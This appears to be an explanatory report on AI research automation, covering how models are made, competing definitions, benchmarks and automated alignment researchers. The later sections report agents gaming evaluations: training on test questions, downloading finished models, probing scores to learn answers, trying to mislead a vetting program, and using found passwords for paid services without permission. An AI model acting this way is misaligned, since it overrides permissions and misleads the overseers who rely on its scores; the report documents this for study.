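# What counts as AI research automation, and why forecasters watch it

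## How AI models are made and why the automation of that work is watched

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing, improving and evaluating AI systems. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program is doing it on a small scale. At the other extreme, AI systems would choose the research questions, run the experiments and build the next model without human help. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already use their best models to help build better ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts.

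AI research automation has three strands. In automated AI research, AI systems take over steps of ordinary research on AI models, such as proposing an experiment, coding it, running it and interpreting the results. In automated algorithm discovery, a machine search produces many candidate procedures for a class of problems and keeps those rated highest by an automatic scorer, a program that grades solutions without human judgement. In automated theorem proving, AI systems write mathematical proofs, often in a language precise enough for a small program, called a proof checker, to verify every step. Better algorithms can make AI models cheaper to train, and checkable proofs are good exercises for training them.

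What AI systems can do, what companies use them for, and how that use affects the pace of progress are separate questions. A model may be capable of work that nobody gives it. A company may also give AI systems a great deal of work and advance no faster, because something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits its progress.

### How a model comes about

A current language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Researchers train the network by repeatedly showing it examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, researchers mostly have to try a change to how a model is made to find out what it will do.

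*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a standard form. In the next stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text from the text that precedes it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends not to follow instructions.

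Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by reward: the model attempts a task, some process scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can rate the answers, but this is slow and expensive. For mathematics and programming, a program can check whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, so developers can repeat the exercise as often as their chips allow. Much of the labour then shifts to inventing tasks and building environments, the simulated settings in which the model attempts them.

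Reinforcement learning also produced the "reasoning" models that are now standard. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when given more computing power at the time of use.

Between rounds of post-training, developers evaluate the model, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them compare models, but if the questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Benchmarks also mostly leave out tasks with a vague brief, a lot of background and no clear measure of success because, as Toner and colleagues point out, such tasks are hard to turn into repeatable tests. Much real research is like this. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as an "evaluation gap", in which systems perform better under test than in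 use.

Developers build the model into a system by adding software around it, as OpenAI did when it put its GPT-5 models behind the ChatGPT interface, with web access and other features. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. With a suitable scaffold, the model can work as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This loop lets an assistant run the code it writes, find the error and try again, instead of only suggesting code. Most recent research automation depends on this loop.

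Deployment, the last step before a model is used, can be external, to customers, or internal, to the developer's own staff. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies commonly start using a new model for their work before its public release. Outsiders who judge the state of automation from public models are therefore looking at an older generation of tools. After release, developers monitor how the system behaves, update it, and use what they learn to develop the next model.

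### The inputs to progress

Bengio and colleagues name three drivers of progress at the frontier: computing power (usually called "compute"), algorithms and data. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the size of training datasets about two and a half times. Algorithms have also improved, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that puts this gain at two to six times a year. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, attributes a similar figure, about fourfold a year for a single company, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These algorithmic gains come from many sources, including small changes to a model's design that let it learn more from the same data.

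The fourth input is the labour of the researchers who find those changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that labour into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Companies tend to split the work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects should get compute. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets.

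The experiments use a lot of computing power. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes. Experiment compute is the computing power used to try out ideas, as distinct from training or serving the finished product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs that produce released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of roughly $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the money went to experiments, generating synthetic data (training material that software produces), and models that were never released.

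These estimates cover three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure dollars rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the calculations could be lower than their share of the money. The sums are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion for compute of all kinds, roughly triple the year before. Still, by these estimates, most of the research budget for compute goes on finding out what to do, which the phrase "training a model" obscures.

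Of the four inputs, labour is the one that a finished model can most directly replace. A better language model does not by itself produce more chips, which are made in factories. But research consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code, which developers train these models to do. Developers also know their models' strengths well and have a strong incentive to tune them for their own daily tasks. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built alone.

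Replacing human researchers with AI matters more because models can be copied. A company that wants another good researcher must find one, and training a person takes years. Once a model can do a researcher's job, adding another copy requires only the computing power to run it. Chan and colleagues observe that many copies could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as compute is available.

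That last condition matters because the copies would draw on the same stock of chips as the experiments they would run. How much extra labour helps when compute for experiments stays scarce is a main point of dispute in models of the feedback from automation to progress. The argument also assumes that research can be broken down into the kinds of tasks that models handle well. Hyperdimensional takes as a premise that much of the work is software engineering. It is plausible that models can handle the engineering half of the job, but much less obvious that they can decide which line of research is worth a year's compute.

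### Who follows these developments, and why

The idea of machines improving machines long predates language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

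Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything. People are now concerned about much less capable systems, which do some research tasks well and others badly. Some observers see these systems as the start of the loop he described. Others see them as one more programming tool, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

Forecasters watch the automation of AI research because self-reinforcing progress would throw off any prediction that extends past trends. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction.

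Developers follow the automation of AI research both as a risk and as a goal. Several of them treat the ability to automate this work as a trigger for stronger safeguards in their safety policies, yet they are also trying to achieve it. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Government bodies have less information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has voluntary technical partnerships with companies. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of automation inside those companies depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to release. Early transparency rules in the European Union and California do little to change that. Even good figures would not settle how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits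 Anthropic with publishing several measures of AI's role in its development work, but finds no proposed level at which those measures would trigger limits.

The CSET report gives two reasons for concern, both taken from earlier work. One is that people will understand and control less of the research. As AI systems do more of it, people will probably get fewer results they can follow and have less time to review each one. Competition discourages companies from slowing down to check. Staff who take little part in the work will find it harder to spot and prevent harms from the resulting systems. Some workshop participants raised a more speculative danger, that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could use its role in the research to pursue them.

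Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, since agents produce more code and make more decisions per hour than people can check, and researchers who stop working in the code lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice mistakes. It could also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Researchers with fewer routine chores could spend the time on review, although Chan and colleagues concede that the time might go to making models more capable.

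The other reason is that faster research would give executives, legislators and the public less time to react between the arrival of a capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its consequences. The models inside companies may also get further ahead of those in public use, so that outsiders learn of advances late. Faster research could produce protective tools sooner too, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether the net effect would be good or bad. They worry that progress on safety may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure than capability, while retraining workers or writing sensible rules takes years however fast research moves.

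The two concerns depend on different facts. A company could hand most of its experiments to agents and end up with staff who know less about their own models, even if it advanced no faster than before. People would lose reaction time only if automation sped up progress. The extreme case is a takeoff, a rapid advance to AI far beyond human level. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed widely about how likely a takeoff is, but most thought it possible enough to justify preparing now.

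## What counts as automating AI research

People who agree on the facts about an AI company can still disagree about how much of its research it has automated. One person may count every line of code an assistant suggests, while another counts only experiments an agent ran from start to finish. They may also disagree about whether testing a model or designing a chip is AI research. Two definitions that researchers published early in 2026 differ on several of these points.

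### Two published definitions

In the CSET report, Toner and colleagues define AI R&D (research and development) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Their examples are collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, making new tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing better hardware, to the extent that this leads to better AI. They define automated AI R&D as any use of AI that accelerates progress in that work.

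Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, count all the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems as AI research, explicitly including work on safety and security. They call it automation when AI carries out parts of that research, from coming up with ideas to analysing results, whether or not the work goes faster.

If a team hands its debugging to an agent but spends longer checking the fixes than it would have spent writing them, it has automated part of its research under GovAI's definition but not under CSET's, because nothing has accelerated. Such teams may well exist. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. One of the eight AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) similarly complained that AI-written code contained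 errors that took time to find.

CSET's condition has some merit, since most people who watch this field do so because automation might speed up progress, but it makes the definition hard to apply. Nobody can tell whether a use of AI qualifies until someone has measured its effect, and people disagree about that effect. The condition also makes the claim that automation accelerates research true by definition. Anyone who wants to test that claim needs a definition like GovAI's, which leaves the question open.

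The condition also covers some odd cases. An AI system that screens job applicants for a research team could accelerate progress without doing any research. Read literally, CSET's definition includes such a system, but GovAI's does not.

The definitions also differ on whether safety research counts. An agent that only tests whether a model will help with dangerous requests fits GovAI's definition but not CSET's, at least on a literal reading, because the tests do not make the model more capable. Toner and colleagues do not apply this strictly, since they list safety training among the ways AI already assists AI R&D. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. If a test shows a model ignoring its instructions, the developer can correct this in post-training, and the corrected model may be both safer and more useful. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic also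 includes safety work in AI R&D when it publishes figures on automation. It seems best to include safety research but count it separately, because companies may automate it faster or slower than the rest.

The positions reverse for AI-designed chips. CSET's definition includes them. Chan and colleagues do not mention hardware in their description of the pipeline, although the phrase "developing and improving AI systems" might cover it. Owen deliberately excludes chip design. He grants that it could strongly affect AI research, but it is not part of what AI researchers themselves do, and excluding it kept his question manageable. Whether to include chip design depends on what the count is for. Better chips give researchers more computing power, so they matter to anyone forecasting the pace of progress, but they are little help in measuring how much of the researchers' own work AI has taken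 over.

### What the work consists of

Either definition needs a list of the work AI might take over. Owen's interviewees described a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result, often moving back and forth between them. For example, an engineer coding an experiment might get an unexpected result, guess the cause, and run a smaller experiment to check it before continuing the original. Owen sorted their descriptions into six areas of work, two of which, communication and studying other people's work, are outside the cycle.

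Each area covers different kinds of work. Designing an experiment can mean building a rough first version, making an established system faster, or hunting for bugs. Creating hypotheses includes choosing a research direction and turning it into a detailed plan, and senior researchers often do the choosing while juniors do the planning. The mix also varies among researchers. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate job, whereas one who worked on large models carefully tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet.

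Epoch AI returned to the problem two years later with a much more detailed list. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations. The closest occupation to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". One of its listed tasks, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

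Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes an inventory for this one field, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each has subcategories, and those under Run include monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished model available to its users. The table roughly matches the two lists and gives an example task for each area.

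| Area of work in the 2024 interviews | Example task | Nearest category in the 2026 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing which problem to work on | Decide |
| Designing experiments | Writing code to try out a change to a model's structure | Design, Build |
| Running experiments | Reading the logs of a training run for signs of trouble | Run |
| Analysing results | Working out whether the results support the hypothesis | Analyze |
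| Communication | Explaining a result to others on the project | Communicate |
| Studying other work | Reading earlier papers at the start of a project | None of its own |

Dividing research into tasks takes judgement. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and took particular care over tasks that require research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. The inventory describes how people do research now. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems might make progress in very different ways, which the inventory would miss.

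### Degrees of automation

Toner and colleagues do not try to separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real research mixes the two in complicated ways. That is reasonable for a broad survey, but it obscures how well the researcher still knows the code. Owen takes a finer distinction from labour economics. Technology can replace labour in a task entirely, make the worker more productive, or lower the skill the task requires.

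Epoch AI rates the automation of a single task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful, for instance for looking something up. At 2, it speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

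A sensible definition counts a task as automated, rather than assisted, from 4 onward, where the person stops assembling the work and starts supervising it. A stricter definition could start at 5.

Automation can extend beyond a single task to a project or to the whole research process. An experiment that Owen discussed with his interviewees shows how assistance differs from automating a task. It involved replacing a model's attention mechanism, the part that works out which words in a text are relevant to each other, with a sparser version, then training the model further and measuring its performance. A coding assistant that suggests lines while an engineer makes the change is assisting, whereas an agent that makes the change from a written description and reports the measurements has automated a task.

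An agent that runs a project gets a goal instead of a description. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, quotes a researcher who imagined telling an agent to work out how to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%. The agent would have to decide for itself whether to try sparse attention. If AI automated the whole process, AI systems would also set the target. They would choose which abilities to improve, divide the computing power among projects, and decide when to train the next model.

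Automating every task in a project, one at a time, does not necessarily automate the project. Another interviewee pointed out that when an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher has to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. If that means redoing the work, the agent has saved no effort. The tasks also depend on one another in ways that a list of tasks doesn't show. One researcher told Owen that he learned which decisions a new method involved by writing the code himself, and that he needed this knowledge when something went wrong later. If an agent does the coding, the person who interprets the results may do it worse.

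Automating the whole research process is a demanding standard, and it would be a mistake to wait for that before paying attention. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticises the argument in an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before anyone has fully automated it.

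### Why a share of tasks is not a share of labour or of progress

A count of the tasks in an inventory that AI now does leaves out how long each task takes and how long researchers wait for experiments to run. In a made-up project, one researcher spends 100 hours working on ten tasks. Six are routine and take 5 hours each, or 30 hours in total, and the other four take the remaining 70. The researcher also waits 100 hours for chips to run the experiments and can do nothing else on the project during that time, so the project takes 200 hours.

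Now AI takes over the six routine tasks, which are 60% of the tasks but 30% of the labour, and does them almost instantly. The researcher spends 10 hours checking the output, so the net saving is 20 hours. The project takes 180 hours instead of 200 and runs about 1.1 times as fast. Even if AI took over all ten tasks and nobody had to check the output, the project would still need its 100 hours of chip time and would run only twice as fast.

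Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to account for most of the total time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the code.

The share of tasks automated can also understate the effect on research output. Suppose that choosing the project is one of the ten tasks and takes 5 of the 100 hours, and that one project in four produces something useful. An AI system that took over this choice and raised the success rate to one in two would automate only 10% of the tasks and 5% of the labour, but it would double the output. Real research is somewhat like this. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and creating hypotheses, which seemed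 to take little time compared with coding and debugging.

The share of tasks automated also depends on how finely someone has divided the work. If the inventory listed the six routine tasks as a single entry, the project would have five tasks and AI would have automated one of them, or 20%, even though the research itself would be the same. Some tasks may also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways of communicating with each other.

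Shares of labour are a better measure because they account for how long tasks take, but estimates still vary widely between researchers. When Owen asked how much an agent capable of experiments like the sparse-attention one would help, one researcher said it would automate 60% of his time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting many months. The first had spent at least a month programming variants of sparse attention, so his estimate reflects his job as much as the agent's abilities.

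Measuring progress itself takes more than a list of tasks or tests of ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

### Hard cases

A compiler translates code into instructions a chip can carry out. People once did this work by hand, and AI research would be impractically slow without compilers. But compilers don't meet either definition, because both require the use of AI, and an ordinary compiler follows rules its programmers wrote. In practice, programmers still have to inspect an AI agent's code, whereas they seldom inspect a compiler's output because, as Chan and colleagues note, compiler bugs are rare.

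Hyperparameter tuning is a closer case. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as how much each training step can change the weights. A simple program can try hundreds of combinations overnight and keep the best one. This fully automates a real research task, but it involves no AI beyond the model under test, so neither definition covers it. Owen similarly says that most of the success of AutoML, the field that automates well-defined steps in applying machine learning, came from methods that predate AI, or at least predate neural networks. That qualification is sensible because some tuning programs fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next settings, and whether that counts as AI is largely a matter of taste.

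Owen names neural architecture search as an exception, citing work by Zoph and Le from 2016. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in a network. Zoph and Le used one neural network, called a controller, to design other networks. Software built a network from each design, trained it, and measured its accuracy on examples held back from training. Zoph and Le trained the controller by reinforcement learning, using that accuracy as the reward.

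This clearly meets GovAI's definition, since an AI system did the work of proposing and refining designs. It meets CSET's if the search found good designs sooner than researchers would have, which is not obvious for a method that trains a new network to test each idea. The search could run without human help, so it would rate near the top of Epoch AI's scale. But people had chosen the building blocks, the training data and the measure of success, so a high rating on this one narrow task is very weak evidence about the rest of the process.

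A language model that grades training data does work that people used to do, or would have done if there had been enough of them. Toner and colleagues report that developers now use language models as judges on a massive scale to filter data, grade solutions and help with safety training. GovAI's definition covers this, and CSET's does too if the grading improves capabilities faster than the alternatives. But a model may judge millions of documents that no company would have paid people to read, so counting each judgement as a piece of research labour would suggest that AI already does nearly all the work. It makes more sense to treat the grading as one task among many, and the researchers' work of writing the grading standard and checking that it works as another.

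Whether producing synthetic data counts as automating AI research depends on what the AI system was doing when it produced the data. A language model that writes practice problems for the next model is carrying out part of the research pipeline, because Chan and colleagues include generating datasets in the design of experiments. A short program that fills random numbers into arithmetic problems produces synthetic data without any AI. A chatbot's replies to customers may also end up in a training set, but the chatbot was serving customers when it wrote them. The research work was choosing the conversations and preparing them for training. Whether the data later improves the system that wrote it is a question about feedback and doesn't affect whether producing it counts.

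The coding assistant is the most common case and the one that most needs a rule about purpose. An engineer who uses it to fix the code for an AI experiment is automating AI research to a small degree, but not when she uses it to fix a billing page. Under CSET's definition, the first use would also have to save time, and she may not know whether it did. The degree of automation depends on how she works, since accepting or rejecting each suggestion counts as assistance, while describing the experiment and coming back for the results counts as automating a task.

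### A working test

These cases suggest a test close to GovAI's definition. A use of AI counts as AI research automation if a trained model does some of the work of developing, improving or evaluating an AI system, and someone is using it for that purpose. The model does not have to save time or work alone. Anyone applying the test should record separately which task the model does, to what degree, and how this affects the pace of research.

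Some automated algorithm discovery and theorem proving counts as automating AI research, and some does not. Using a language model to search for a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, counts if a developer runs the search to make models cheaper. A proof in number theory does not count merely because an AI system wrote it, but it would if a developer had set the problem to train or test the system.

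The words "trained model" make it unclear whether some searches count. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the improvements, can produce good results without learning the way a neural network does, yet many people would call it AI. The same uncertainty applies to the statistical tuning programs.

It is also unsettled whether chip design counts, since AI systems run on chips but chips are not part of the model. Forecasts of the pace of progress should include chip design, while measures of how much of researchers' work AI has taken over should exclude it or report it separately. Engineers who keep a finished model running for customers are a similarly unclear case. Epoch AI includes their work in its inventory. Chan and colleagues would exclude staff who build products on top of existing models from a count of AI researchers, but engineers who keep the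 model itself available fall somewhere between those staff and researchers.

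## Tests of whether AI systems can do AI research

Like most benchmarks, tests of whether AI systems can do AI research usually use tasks that can be scored automatically. If the task is to make training code run faster, for example, a program can time the code and check that it still works. Open-ended research, in which the researcher must also decide what to test and what would count as success, can't be scored this way. An expert has to read the work, which can take days, and experts may disagree about it.

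AI systems do well on many of the scored tasks and beat skilled people at some. There is much less evidence on open-ended research, and what exists is less favorable.

### Tasks that a program can score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main benchmarks. RE-Bench gives agents seven engineering problems from machine learning research and a time limit, and their scores can be compared with those of human experts. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, so agents can be ranked against the human entrants. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate AI research. CORE-Bench supplies the code and data behind a published study, and the agent has to get the code running and reproduce the results.

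AI systems can quickly saturate such tests, meaning that their scores get too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones. According to Anthropic, they succeeded at CORE-Bench about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce somebody else's experiment, which is a useful research skill, but the right answer is known in advance.

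*PostTrainBench* (2026) introduces a test that is closer to a developer's own work. An agent gets a small base model, one high-end chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark by post-training it. According to Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets no starter code or suggested strategy and picks its own data and training method. The full test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, health questions and general conversation.

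The best agent in the original paper scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a new scaffold for this kind of work, gives more recent scores:

| Who did the post-training | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the base models) | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.2% |
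| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold | 32.9% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The results varied widely between benchmarks. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, the models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94%, compared with 85% for the developers' models. On problems from a US mathematics competition, GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 7.5%, compared with 29% for the developers' models. The higher tool-calling score is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol trained a separate model for each benchmark, whereas a developer's released model has to be good at everything.

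Changing only the scaffold raised GLM-5.2's score by more than seven points. The new scaffold makes the agent choose from a library of methods drawn from over 300 papers, and change only one part of the training process at a time so that it can tell what caused an improvement. An ordinary agent tends to settle on a familiar method and then adjust the details. *TrainExplorer* reports a strategy-switching rate of 37.5% with the new scaffold and 9.5% with Claude Code.

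Some agents also cheated, which researchers call reward hacking. Some trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Others found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A high score on a test like this is therefore weak evidence of research ability until someone has checked how the agent got it.

In a narrower test, Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

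The size of the 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain, and it does not mean that the company can now train its models 52 times faster. The comparisons between models, and with a person, are more informative because everyone starts from the same code. In under a year, Claude went from somewhat below a skilled person's result to far above it at this kind of work, where the goal is fixed and each attempt gets a clear measurement.

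METR's measure, the time horizon, is more general. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 12 hours. The model itself may take more or less time, and it may not do as well on tasks unlike those in the set.

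According to Anthropic's account of these results, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. This time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. But METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure, and in June 2026 it did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The time horizon is now a poor way to compare the strongest models, though the earlier rise is hard to dispute.

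### AI-written papers under peer review

One way to test whether an AI system can carry out a whole research project is to have it write a paper, then send the paper to reviewers who don't know who wrote it. Sakana AI did this with the second version of its AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. This version searches a branching tree of possible experiments and doesn't need template code from people.

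Kirgis and colleagues recount that three of the system's papers were submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The standard at a workshop is usually lower than at the main conference. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

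Kirgis and colleagues doubt that passing peer review is strong evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an AI wrote it. NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a company can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Sakana did report the two papers that fell short, but one success in three is weak evidence when reviewing is so noisy.

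### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has gone further with agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a stand-in for a problem people may face later, that of supervising an AI system more capable than they are. A small model acts as the supervisor and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly. The agents have to find a way to train a larger model on these labels so that it outperforms the small one.

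Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

*share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

The ceiling is how well the larger model does after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, posted its findings to a shared forum, and could submit any number of answers for scoring. One of their methods kept only the examples whose labels matched how the larger model already grouped similar examples.

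The agents did best when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because it stopped them from running a quick, small experiment before committing to a large one.

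The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had far more hours. The 0.97 probably also overstates how well the method works, since an agent with unlimited submissions could retrain from different random starting points and pick the best score. Some agents went further and changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which answer was right. In a task that involved judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

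Results on other data are a better guide to what the agents had discovered. They had developed their best method on data about which chat answers people prefer. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it still achieved about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

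Anthropic has called this an open-ended research project. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents never had to decide what counted as success. According to the summary itself, the problem was unusually well suited to automation.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate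 program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

For each failure, that program used three to five benchmarks. It calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. No progress on any one benchmark gives zero overall, so an agent gained little from a trick that worked on only one.

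For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for each of those seven the agents found a better method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

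Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in the scoring. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The study shows that agents can search many plausible fixes cheaply, but it does not show how an expert given the same chance to experiment would compare.

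Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result applies only to guidance about methods, because people had already defined each failure and chosen the benchmarks, and the agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier work.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of them became a reported result. In most cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In others it had copied a benchmark's format into its training data or tried to mislead the program that vetted its plans. The researchers warn that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could do more harm.

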